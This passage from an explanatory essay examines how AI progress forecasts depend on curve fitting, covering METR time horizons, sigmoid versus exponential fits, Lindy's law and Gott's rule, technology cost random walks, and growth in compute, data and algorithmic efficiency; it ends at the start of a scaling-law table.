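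A long window averages out more noise, but it assumes that progress still works as it did in 2019. A short window follows recent conditions more closely but relies on fewer models. METR's revised results include only 11 record-setting models, and METR gives no confidence interval for the doubling time since 2024. For the period since 2023, the interval is 107 to 161 days, and that range alone puts the arrival of month-long tasks anywhere from 13 to 20 months away. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the trend is visible over several years but disappears in the noise over shorter periods. In 2025 most of the leading models had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks.

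The choice of tasks also affects the slope. On METR's older suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. When METR revised the suite, its estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

### The March 2026 correction

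In the example above, the 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 includes a correction that METR made on 3 March 2026, but the three doubling times date from before it. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that METR's software had penalized steep curves when fitting each model's success against task length, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length, so the error inflated their horizons. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

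The mismatch makes little difference to the example. Cutting the last model's horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling from the 6.5 since GPT-4, which would lengthen the doubling time by roughly 5%. Newer models have since shortened the estimated doubling time. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* gives doubling times of about 188 days over all years and 129 days since 2023, taken from a later METR results file with models up to April 2026.

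Other reasonable choices change the newest results more than the correction did. METR's curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so when a strong model fails a few of them, the fit becomes shallower and the 50% horizon longer. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published gives a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 did very well on five public research-engineering tasks. The human task times also contain errors, and the longest times are more likely to be overestimates. METR's rough adjustment for this gives 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR warns against relying on that figure.

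Starting from 7 hours 11 minutes instead of 12 hours adds three quarters of a doubling, which delays the projected date for month-long tasks by two to five months. Fitting the line to data from 2019 onward rather than from 2024 onward changes the date by about 14 months. The slope therefore affects the date more than the exact position of the last point does. However, most of METR's alternatives lower the estimates for recent models more than for old ones, so they would also make the line less steep.

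### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

A straight line on a logarithmic scale rises without limit. Someone who suspects that horizons will level off can instead fit a logistic curve, the standard sigmoid, but the early part of the curve is almost no help in estimating how high it will go.

Let E be the value that pure exponential growth would have reached by now, y the value on the logistic curve that starts out with it, and K the ceiling. The logistic curve is

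y = E / (1 + E/K)

While E is tiny compared with K, the bottom of the fraction is nearly 1 and the two curves coincide. Multiplying both sides by the bottom of the fraction gives y + yE/K = E, so the gap E − y is yE/K. Dividing by E gives the gap as a share of the exponential:

(E − y) / E = y / K

A logistic curve falls below the exponential by a fraction equal to its current value divided by its ceiling. The gap is 10% at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% at half the ceiling, which is the inflection point.

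A forecaster who wants to find the ceiling has to work backwards from the gap. Suppose the latest horizon is exactly 12 hours. The ceiling then depends on what the exponential fitted to earlier models predicted for that date:

| Predicted by the exponential | Gap | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 12.1 hours | 0.8% | 1,452 hours |
| 12.5 hours | 4% | 300 hours |
| 13 hours | 7.7% | 156 hours |
| 15 hours | 20% | 60 hours |
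| 24 hours | 50% | 24 hours |

Whether systems ever reach a 167-hour month depends on the half-hour difference between the second row and the third. No measurement of horizons is nearly that precise. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. With an interval that wide, a 10% gap can't be detected, and even a 50% gap would be hard to establish from a single model. Testing more models helps less than one might expect, because METR uses the same tasks for all of them, so their measurements share some errors.

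If progress follows a logistic curve, its growth slows substantially soon after the slowdown becomes visible. Growing from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it, where the curve has its inflection point, takes 3.2 of the original doubling times. If the original doubling time were 131 days, the trend could still look exponential 14 months before the inflection point.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new results, gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve. The first is that METR has seen no evidence of growth slowing down. This is weak support for an exponential, since a logistic curve would also show no visible slowing until it was well on the way to its ceiling. The second is that small differences in the early data produce "wildly different asymptotes", as the table above shows. This is a good reason not to trust any ceiling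 fitted to such data, but not a reason to believe that no ceiling exists. Data that stay close to an exponential can rule out a ceiling near the present value. If the latest horizon is within a factor of two of the exponential's prediction, a logistic ceiling must be at least twice that horizon.

A statistical reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found the same problem in METR's actual results up to GPT-5.2 (December 2025). It estimates task difficulty and model ability together, and lets ability follow one of four paths over time: a straight line, two kinds of accelerating curve, or a curve that levels off. All four fit about equally well, judged by how well they predict results and by a measure that allows for overfitting. But their forecasts differ greatly, and on the path that levels off, systems almost never reach month-long tasks. A METR researcher objected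 that the alternatives would probably fit badly if the data went back to 2019. After a refit that included the older models, the four paths still fit almost equally well.

### A sigmoid fitted in hours

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a sigmoid, a curve that levels off at a ceiling, to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). METR had claimed that a sigmoid fitted to its data would have an inflection point far in the future. Their fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

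Much of the disagreement comes from the loss function, the quantity that a fitting method minimises. METR uses squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues used squared errors in the horizon itself, measured in hours. Suppose one curve puts GPT-4 at 15 minutes when METR measured 5.4, and another puts GPT-5 at 124 minutes when METR measured 138. In minutes, the second curve's squared error is about twice the first's. On a logarithmic scale, the first curve's squared error is about 90 times the second's, because the first curve is wrong by a factor of 2.8 and the second by only 11%.

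The errors in METR's measurements are roughly proportional to the horizon. On the older suite, METR's interval was 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5, about a factor of two on either side of each estimate. This favours the logarithmic fit, because a fit in hours gives most weight to the few newest models, whose horizons are the least certain in absolute terms, and almost ignores the growth from seconds to minutes before 2024.

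Ge and colleagues also built a model with two components. It treats a system's horizon as the product of a "base" ability, from training on large amounts of text and from ordinary fine-tuning, and a multiplier for "reasoning", the step-by-step working that companies began training models to do with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. When each component follows its own sigmoid, the base ability has its inflection on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning multiplier on 6 June 2026. They tried two other shapes for the components as well, and compared the mean squared errors of all the curves in predicting horizons:

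| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 |

Judging by their size, these numbers are in squared minutes, so the typical error is about 5 minutes for the single sigmoid and 18 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues caution that the comparison is unfair. They fitted the single sigmoid by minimising exactly this error, while METR minimised a different one, and the two-component models were fitted to successes and failures on individual tasks. The effect is visible in the last row, where two exponentials together have a far larger error than METR's one, although a more flexible curve should fit at least as well if both are fitted to minimise the same error. The errors were also calculated on the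 same 15 models that the curves were fitted to, so they don't directly measure how well any curve predicts.

Ge and colleagues say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. They do not claim to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. A later version, accepted as a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, states the same modest aim in its abstract but has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

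### What the next models did

The single sigmoid implies a plateau that can be checked against later models. Ge and colleagues don't give its height, but a sigmoid is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. On the suite they used, METR put o3, from April 2025, at 94 minutes and Grok 4, from July, at 109. The curve must therefore have been at about 100 minutes at its inflection point on 6 June, which makes the ceiling roughly 200 minutes.

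In December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, METR published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same suite. At 289 minutes it was already above the ceiling, but the preprint's list of 15 models stops just before Opus 4.5. The interval for that estimate ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, too wide for the result alone to show that the ceiling was wrong. METR then estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and, in May 2026, about 16 hours for Mythos Preview. Those two results come from the revised suite, on which horizons tend to be longer. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% with the revision. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage brings it to only about five hours, well below the lower bound of 8.5 hours for Mythos Preview.

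In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander lists cases where forecasters predicted a slowdown too early, starting with the Wharton sigmoid. The list also includes solar power, where official forecasters predicted year after year that installations would level off, but they kept growing. Alexander argues that a trend that must eventually flatten won't necessarily do so when someone analyses it.

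The later models rule out an early plateau at around three hours. The two-component model is harder to judge because, according to Ge and colleagues, its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flattens only after that. If horizons had doubled every 196 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, they would reach about six and a half hours by July, and Mythos Preview was probably past that by May. So horizons seem to have grown faster than either curve predicted, but METR's suite ran out of hard tasks before the predicted flattening was due to begin.

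Some evidence goes against the idea that base ability was levelling off. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out its reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). A trend fitted to models from 2019 to April 2026 had given a median forecast of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra's time horizon in 2026 is estimated at roughly 8 minutes to 1 hour. The test is imperfect, because Astra solves nearly all the tasks in the suite, and answering without written reasoning isn't quite what Ge and colleagues mean by base ability. Still, if they were right, this sort of ability should have been growing slowly.

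Their argument that growth may depend on new methods still holds. Their proof covers several technologies whose effects multiply, each following its own sigmoid and levelling off in turn. On a logarithmic scale the technologies' growth rates add up, so each one that levels off reduces total growth by its share. If three equal technologies together double capability every 100 days, the doubling time rises to 150 days after the first levels off and 300 days after the second, and growth stops after the third. The trend can stay exponential only if new technologies arrive about as fast as old ones level off.

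Alexander's history of the airspeed record shows both outcomes. Propellers gave way to turbojets and other engines, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to develop the next engine. A line fitted to the record while it was rising would not have shown whether another engine was coming, and METR's line has the same limitation. Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to judge whether there will be another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

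### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Other researchers found that progress sped up over the same period instead. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began growing 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives the rates as about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 after it. METR's time horizon shows a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

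Linear growth on the ECI can correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon. Naam equates five ECI points with one doubling of the 80% horizon, so a gain of 15 points a year would double the horizon about every 122 days. A forecaster who calls progress on the ECI linear therefore doesn't disagree with one who calls progress on METR's chart exponential.

The size of the acceleration depends on the oldest scores. In Epoch AI's table, the best score rose from 109.0 in December 2021 to 127.3 in April 2024, or about 8 points a year. If we start instead from GPT-3.5, released in March 2022 with a score of 118.6, the rate is only about 4 points a year, which makes the later acceleration look much larger. Epoch AI warns that its estimates for models before 2023 are very uncertain. Even the uncertainty interval for GPT-4's score spans 18 points, equal to more than two years of growth at 8 points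 a year.

In a longer study in April 2026, Epoch AI compared curves by how well they predicted models that had not been used to fit them. It took four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a coding benchmark that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. For each measure the procedure was as follows:

1. Fit eight curves to the models released up to a certain date. The candidates ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date.
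2. Record how far each curve misses the models of the following six months.
3. Add the next model to the data, fit the curves again and repeat.
4. Rank the curves by their average error.

This is a much better test than Ge and colleagues' comparison, because all the curves have the same target and none can score better by matching noise in the models used to fit it. Epoch AI also repeated the test with different selections of models, such as only record-setters or only the main numbered releases of three companies. One version filled in the days between releases, since a company that releases models more often can otherwise seem to progress faster.

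On three of the four measures, other curves fit the data better than a single straight line. The best fit overall used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for the reasoning models. Other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. Its restrictions on attempts and tools may explain this, because companies have not focused their recent training on working under such limits. But WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models.

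The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, so Epoch AI warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. Lewis suggests that the acceleration on both the ECI and METR's horizon could come from a shared flaw in measurement, because researchers design benchmarks around what current models can nearly do. In that case, the two measures would not independently confirm the acceleration. Epoch AI's result therefore supports a real change in 2024 on checkable technical work, but it remains open whether the change extends to other work.

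The models of early 2026 raised the possibility of a second acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend at 50% success, well within the margin of error, and on or slightly below it at 80%. Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, but outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's version. Todd thought the likeliest explanations were chance and an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not keep repeating. Based on Anthropic's index, he expected an 80% horizon of about 6 hours and said this result was one to watch. METR's figure was about 4 hours, so the acceleration on this test was smaller than the index suggested.

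### Checking a fitted curve

Anyone who meets a forecast based on a fitted curve can check it in this order:

1. Look at the scale on the vertical axis. See whether the trend is straight in points, in hours or in the logarithm of hours, and convert it before comparing it with another forecast.
2. Move the start of the window. If dropping or adding a year of data moves the arrival date by a year, as it can with METR's horizons, quote the whole range of dates.
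3. Find out which errors the fit minimises. For horizons, whose errors are roughly proportional to their size, logarithms are usually the better choice. Two curves fitted with different loss functions need a common test before anyone ranks them.
4. Read the list of models. It may contain only record-setters or every release, and it may end before a result that was already public.
5. Test the curve on later data. With an old forecast, compare its predictions with the models released since. With a new one, leave out the last six months, fit the curve again and see how far it misses them.

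## Estimating how long a trend will last

People often respond to charts of AI progress by saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. This is true, since nothing can grow by a constant factor forever, but it doesn't show when growth will slow or what level it will have reached by then. As with METR's horizons, early data don't show this either. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) find the same problem with sigmoids in general.

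*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to base a forecast on the slogan. Its author expects AI to slow down near the level of human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude", and argues that a single constraint is enough to end exponential growth. That is correct, but the constraint will keep machines from reaching human level only if it takes effect below that level. One commenter agrees that growth will follow a sigmoid but expects it to level off far above human level. A forecaster has to know something about the limits to choose between these views, but can say a little about how long the trend will last even without that knowledge.

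### Alexander's default

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Alexander contrasts AI progress with epidemics, which people understand better. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it can forecast when an epidemic will level off. AI forecasters understand part of the process they are forecasting, such as what data centres cost, but they don't know why scaling works or whether it might stop working.

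For readers who distrust the forecasters' models and treat AI as a black box, Alexander proposes Lindy's law, which says to expect a process to last about as long again as it already has. According to Ord's *The Lindy Effect* (2023), the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the law in 1982 after an anecdote about the careers of comedians and the regulars at Lindy's delicatessen.

Most people date the scaling era from 2019, so Alexander treats the trend as seven years old. To get probabilities he assumes a Pareto distribution. If a trend has already reached age t₀, its chance of lasting beyond age t is

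(t₀ / t)^α

where a higher exponent α means that long survival is less likely. With α = 1, a seven-year-old trend has a 7/9 chance of reaching age nine, or 78%. The chance that it ends within two years is the remaining 2/9, which is Alexander's figure of 22%. The same formula gives the trend a 50% chance of lasting another seven years and a 26% chance of lasting another twenty.

Alexander concludes that anyone who claims AI will never reach some worrying level has the burden of proof. He thinks they should either model the process, with projections for things like data centres and algorithms, or explain why Lindy's law is the wrong default.

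This is a fair demand to make of someone whose only argument is the slogan. But the default also makes extrapolation harder to justify the further machines are from human level. If reaching it would take two more years of the trend, the odds are 7 to 2 that the trend lasts that long. If it would take fourteen, the odds are 2 to 1 that it doesn't. A forecaster who needs the trend to continue for decades therefore needs a model as much as the sceptic does.

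### How the answer depends on the start date and the exponent

Alexander also mentions GPT-1 in 2017 as a possible starting point, although OpenAI released that model in 2018. The landmark of 2017 was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. His follow-up essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists other landmarks: modern deep learning in 2010, chatbots in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. Any of these could mark the start of the trend. The table shows the chance that the trend ends within two years, counting from 2026.

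| Trend begins | Age | α = ½ | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 16 years | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| 2017 | 9 years | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 12% | 22% | 40% |
| 2022 | 4 years | 18% | 33% | 56% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 29% | 50% | 75% |

Alexander's wording fits two of the columns, because he expects the trend to continue "on average" for another seven years, and an average can be a mean or a median. Ord shows that if the *mean* remaining life always equals the present age, α must be 2, which gives 40%. If the *median* remaining life always equals the present age, α is 1, which gives 22%, and the mean is infinite. Alexander's calculation uses the median.

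Ord also derives the exponents from different ways things can end. Suppose a trend has the same risk of ending every year, but nobody knows the risk, and every value up to some maximum is equally likely. Each year the trend survives is evidence that the risk is low, so its expected remaining life grows even though the actual risk hasn't changed. In the long run, this gives α = 1.

Pierre-Simon Laplace had worked out the year-by-year version by 1814. After n survivals in a row, the chance of failure on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). A trend that has survived seven years therefore has a 1/9 chance of ending in the next year and, if it survives that year, a 1/10 chance of ending in the year after. The chance that it ends within two years is 20%, very close to Alexander's 22%.

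If the yearly risk instead rises in proportion to the trend's age, and only the scale of the risk is unknown, α is 2. It is ½ for something whose strength drifts up and down at random until it hits a floor. The right exponent therefore depends on whether the trend gets harder to sustain as it ages. AI progress has depended on spending more on chips and power each year, which fits a rising risk better than a constant one. Someone who accepts the 2019 start date therefore has a reason to prefer a figure nearer 40% than 22%, unless new methods keep making progress cheaper.

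The estimate also depends on what counts as the end of a trend. Alexander's rule is about when a trend "changes shape", which can include speeding up. Epoch AI found that the pace of progress on its index nearly doubled in April 2024. If that was a change of shape, the present trend is only two years old, and with α = 1 it has an even chance of changing again by 2028. The rule doesn't indicate whether progress would then speed up or slow down.

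Forecasters should measure a trend's age and speed from the same start date. At the rate since 2019, METR's time horizons would take 25 months to grow from 12 hours to a working month. If α is 1, a seven-year-old trend has a 77% chance of lasting that long. At the rate since 2024, the same growth would take 11 months, and a two-year-old trend has a 69% chance of lasting that long. The chances are similar because a later start date makes the trend faster but also younger, and the two effects nearly cancel.

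### Gott's wall and Caves's dogs

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott thought of this way to estimate how long something will last when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969. The Wall was eight years old. He reasoned that he had come at a random time, so there was a 50% chance that his visit fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. If he was at the start of that half, the Wall had stood for a quarter of its life and would last another 24 years, three times its age. If he was at the end, it had stood for three quarters of its life and would last another two years and eight months, a third of its age. The Wall came down 20 years after his visit, in 1989, which was within that range.

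Gott (1993) published the argument in *Nature* as an application of the Copernican principle, the idea that observers should not assume they occupy a special place or time. Under Gott's rule, the chance that something will last at least Y times its present age longer is 1/(1 + Y). For a seven-year-old trend to last two more years, Y is 2/7 and the chance is 7/9. The chance that it ends sooner is 2/9, or about 22%, so Alexander's figure is Gott's rule applied to AI.

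The physicist Carlton Caves criticizes the rule in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). He agrees that a visitor who knows nothing about the Wall's age has a 50% chance of arriving in the middle half of its life. But Gott knew the Wall was eight years old, and Caves argues that the random timing of a visit is irrelevant once the visitor knows the age. The visitor should start from what he already believed about how long such walls last, and rule out every duration shorter than eight years. Gott's rule leaves out these prior beliefs, so it gives a woman celebrating her fiftieth birthday a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. We reject these figures because we know roughly how long people live.

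Caves also offered Gott six bets. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six dogs over ten, he offered to bet $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Under Gott's rule, Gott's expected gain from the six bets was $3,000, but he declined. Caves (2008) reports that all six dogs had died and that he would have won every bet.

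Gott defends the rule by its record, reporting in *Space Longevity* that 94.55% of the 313 world leaders in power on the day his paper appeared left office within the range he had given them at 95% confidence. This doesn't answer Caves, because a method can be right on average over a large group and badly wrong about nearly every member. Ord proves that if someone guesses at random moments that things will last as long again as they already have, the guesses are too low exactly as often as they are too high, whatever the things are. This is true even of people, although the rule predicts ten more years for a ten-year-old and eighty more for an eighty-year-old. Gott's ranges were also very wide. His rule predicted that the musical *Cats* would run for another 100 days to 415 years.

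Caves accepts Gott's rule for things with no identifiable time scale, and he gives a formula for cases that do have one. It sets the yearly risk of ending at age T to

(1 / T) × (T / τ)^β

where τ is the time scale. With β = 0 the time scale drops out and the formula gives Gott's rule. With β = 1 the risk is a constant 1/τ and age doesn't matter. Values in between give some weight to each. Suppose someone thinks that AI spending can't keep growing at its present pace for much more than four years, and therefore sets τ to 4. For a trend that is seven years old, the chances of survival are:

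| | β = 0 (age only) | β = ½ | β = 1 (time scale only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two more years | 78% | 70% | 61% |
| Seven more years | 50% | 33% | 17% |

The four-year time scale is invented, but the pattern is useful. Ignoring what we know about a trend's causes changes the answer moderately over two years but can triple it over seven. Lindy's law is therefore a tolerable default for short forecasts but a poor one for long forecasts, where people have more reason to want a default.

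### Technology costs as a random walk

Another approach is to look at how well trends in other technologies have held up. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for technologies ranging from transistors to beer, and treated the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + noise

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and K is the standard deviation of the noise. Each year in a random walk starts from where the previous one ended, so an unusually good year raises all later years, unlike in an ordinary straight-line fit, and errors accumulate.

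To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond average the last m yearly changes and assume that costs will keep changing at that rate. The expected squared error, in units of K², is

(m − 1) / (m − 3) × (τ + τ² / m)

The τ in the second bracket represents new shocks, which add up year by year. The term τ²/m comes from error in estimating the drift, which grows the further ahead the forecast is and shrinks with a longer history. The fraction in front accounts for also having to estimate K, and it is large only when the history is short.

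For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes up to 2013, with a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. A forecast for 2030 looks 17 years ahead, so the expected change in the logarithm is −1.7, and the price would fall from 82 cents per watt to 15. The formula gives (32/30) × (17 + 289/33), or 27.5. Multiplying its square root, 5.24, by 0.15 gives a typical error of 0.79 in the logarithm. This is a factor of 2.2 in either direction, or a range of about 7 to 33 cents. With only five yearly changes, the typical error would be a factor of more than six.

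Real shocks also tend to persist, so one year of fast progress often follows another. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, they estimated about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, compared with about 2% from the simple formula.

They tested the method by making forecasts from earlier dates and comparing them with what happened. They made more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. After they allowed for persistent shocks, errors grew the further ahead the forecasts looked, much as the theory predicted. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or severely enough to make the forecasts useless. Beyond about eleven years, actual progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few records were long enough to test this. Longer histories gave better forecasts, up to the 16 years they tried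 in their main comparison. If AI behaves like these technologies, this last result favours measuring its growth from 2019 rather than from 2024.

Applying the method to METR's horizons takes some guesswork. Since 2019 the horizons have grown 3.6-fold a year, a rate of 1.28 in natural logarithms, compared with 0.84 for DNA sequencing, the fastest of the 53 technologies. Faster technologies were also noisier, with K equal to roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement, which would make K about 1 for AI horizons. With seven years of history, the forecast for two years ahead is 13-fold growth, with a typical error of a factor of seven. A 12-hour horizon would grow to about 156 hours, with a range from 22 to 1,100. The true noise may well be smaller, since this value of K lies outside Farmer and Lafond's data, but even if it were half as large, the typical error would still be more than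 a factor of 2.5.

The model puts no upper limit on improvement. A random walk can drift away from its trend for years, but the expected rate of improvement never changes, so the method can't estimate when a plateau will begin. The choice of technologies also makes the method's record look better than it should. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. They tested significance on all of each technology's data, including the years to be forecast, so a technology that improved for a decade and then stalled for two decades could have been excluded.

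### Trends that stopped and trends that continued

Both sides can easily find individual trends that support their view. The air speed record that Alexander describes dates from July 1976, when an American SR-71 flew at about 3,530 km/h. Speeds had been rising since the first powered flight in 1903, so in 1976 Lindy's law would have implied even odds of the trend lasting until 2049. The trend stopped because of a lack of demand, not a physical limit. The rocket-powered X-15 had flown about twice as fast in 1967, but it doesn't count for this record because a bomber carried it into the air.

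Processor clock speeds rose for decades and then stalled in the mid-2000s, when faster chips produced more heat than designers could remove. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing, but more slowly. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* quotes an Intel chief executive who said in 2015 that the company's cadence was closer to two and a half years than two. Whether the trend in computing seems to have ended or only slowed therefore depends on whether progress is measured by clock speed or transistor count.

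Alexander's best-known example of the opposite mistake is solar power, which kept growing past every projected plateau. The projections he shows come from the International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* (he calls the agency the "World Energy Organization"). The agency presents them as scenarios based on stated policies, not as forecasts, so they are weaker evidence of bad forecasting than they appear in his chart. Alexander also says that deployment "grows at the same rate" every year, but costs, at least, were less regular. Farmer and Lafond found that module prices fell by about 10% a year from 1980 but strayed far from that trend in the early 2000s. An analyst working then might easily have concluded that the trend was over.

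Forecasters can know that a trend must end without knowing when. Birth rates, for example, can't fall below zero, so any decline has to stop eventually. In countries where rates were falling steadily, United Nations forecasters kept predicting that the decline would slow, but it continued at the same pace. Alexander thinks the rate may finally have levelled off in South Korea, though not yet in Colombia or Chile.

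Two of these four trends stopped, and two continued for much longer than experts expected. This even split is not evidence about AI, because it comes from choosing two cases of each kind. Alexander's list has the same problem, since it contains only premature predictions of a slowdown and so can't show how often such predictions are right. Dreyfus did the reverse in the 1960s, collecting research programmes that had stalled. Farmer and Lafond's full set is better because they chose technologies mainly by whether data were available. In that set, 53 of 66 technologies (80%) improved significantly over their whole record, but this doesn't show how many of the trends lasted.

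A fair comparison would fix the rule for choosing cases before anyone looked at how they turned out. For instance, one could take every technology that had improved exponentially for seven years and count how many kept up the pace for another two. Someone would still have to decide which technologies resemble AI. METR's horizon measures performance, as air speed does, whereas nearly all of Farmer and Lafond's data are costs. The cost of a technology can fall steadily without anyone paying more for it each year, but air speed stopped rising when the next step cost more than anyone would pay. Whether AI is like air speed in this respect depends on how much each further step will cost and whether companies can and will pay for it.

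## Checking whether the inputs can keep growing

AI systems have improved because companies trained them with more computing power and more data, found more efficient methods, and let the finished systems compute for longer on each task. Expecting the trend to continue means predicting that these inputs will keep growing, or that something will replace the ones that stop. This prediction is easier to check than the trend itself, because companies have to order chips, build data centres and raise money well in advance.

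### How fast each input is growing

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates. The one for text dates from 2024 and the others from 2026.

| Input | Growth per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training the largest language models | 5-fold | 4-fold to 6-fold (90% interval) |
| Text for training language models | 3.7-fold | An older estimate |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10-fold | 2-fold to 50-fold (80% interval) |
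| Capacity for running AI agents | 4.6-fold | Based on a single year |

Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 1.49-fold a year. The product of these rates is 5.2, very close to the measured growth in compute. Spending accounts for over three quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

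Companies rarely publish their training compute, so the recent part of this trend is poorly documented. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, from July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. If the record had kept growing 5-fold a year, it would be about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in November 2026. Either companies have trained much larger models without disclosing it, or growth has slowed.

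Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. A 10-fold yearly gain means a model needs a tenth of the training compute to match last year's model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) reviews estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold and gives 10-fold as a best guess. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about 3-fold to 4-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a much higher rate, based on how quickly the compute needed to reach a given test score has fallen. Companies can reduce the compute needed by training a small model on a stronger model's output, which helps them catch up but does less to advance the strongest models.

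If efficiency rose 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two models have fairly similar designs. Epoch AI suggests that much of the gain came from better data. It also cites *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which found that some methods help more as models get larger. In its experiments, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the curves to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, though the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸.

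If this is right, growth in compute produced part of the growth in efficiency. Someone who measured the transformer's advantage each year, as models grew, would have seen steady "algorithmic progress" even if nobody had invented anything new. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the apparent gain would have been much smaller without the increase in compute. Efficiency may therefore not keep improving at the same rate once growth in compute slows.

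Companies can also use more compute when a model runs, for example by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. But the compute available for each task grows more slowly than the total supply if people also run more tasks.

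### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law predicts how well a model will do in training from its size and the amount of data. The standard version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

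The term A / N^α shrinks as the model grows, and B / D^β shrinks as the data grow. E stays the same however large both become, because text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect model couldn't reliably predict whether a stranger's next sentence will begin with "The" or "But".

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so multiplying both the parameters (N) and the tokens (D) by ten takes a hundred times the compute. The table starts from Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their scaling law.

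| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Loss above E |
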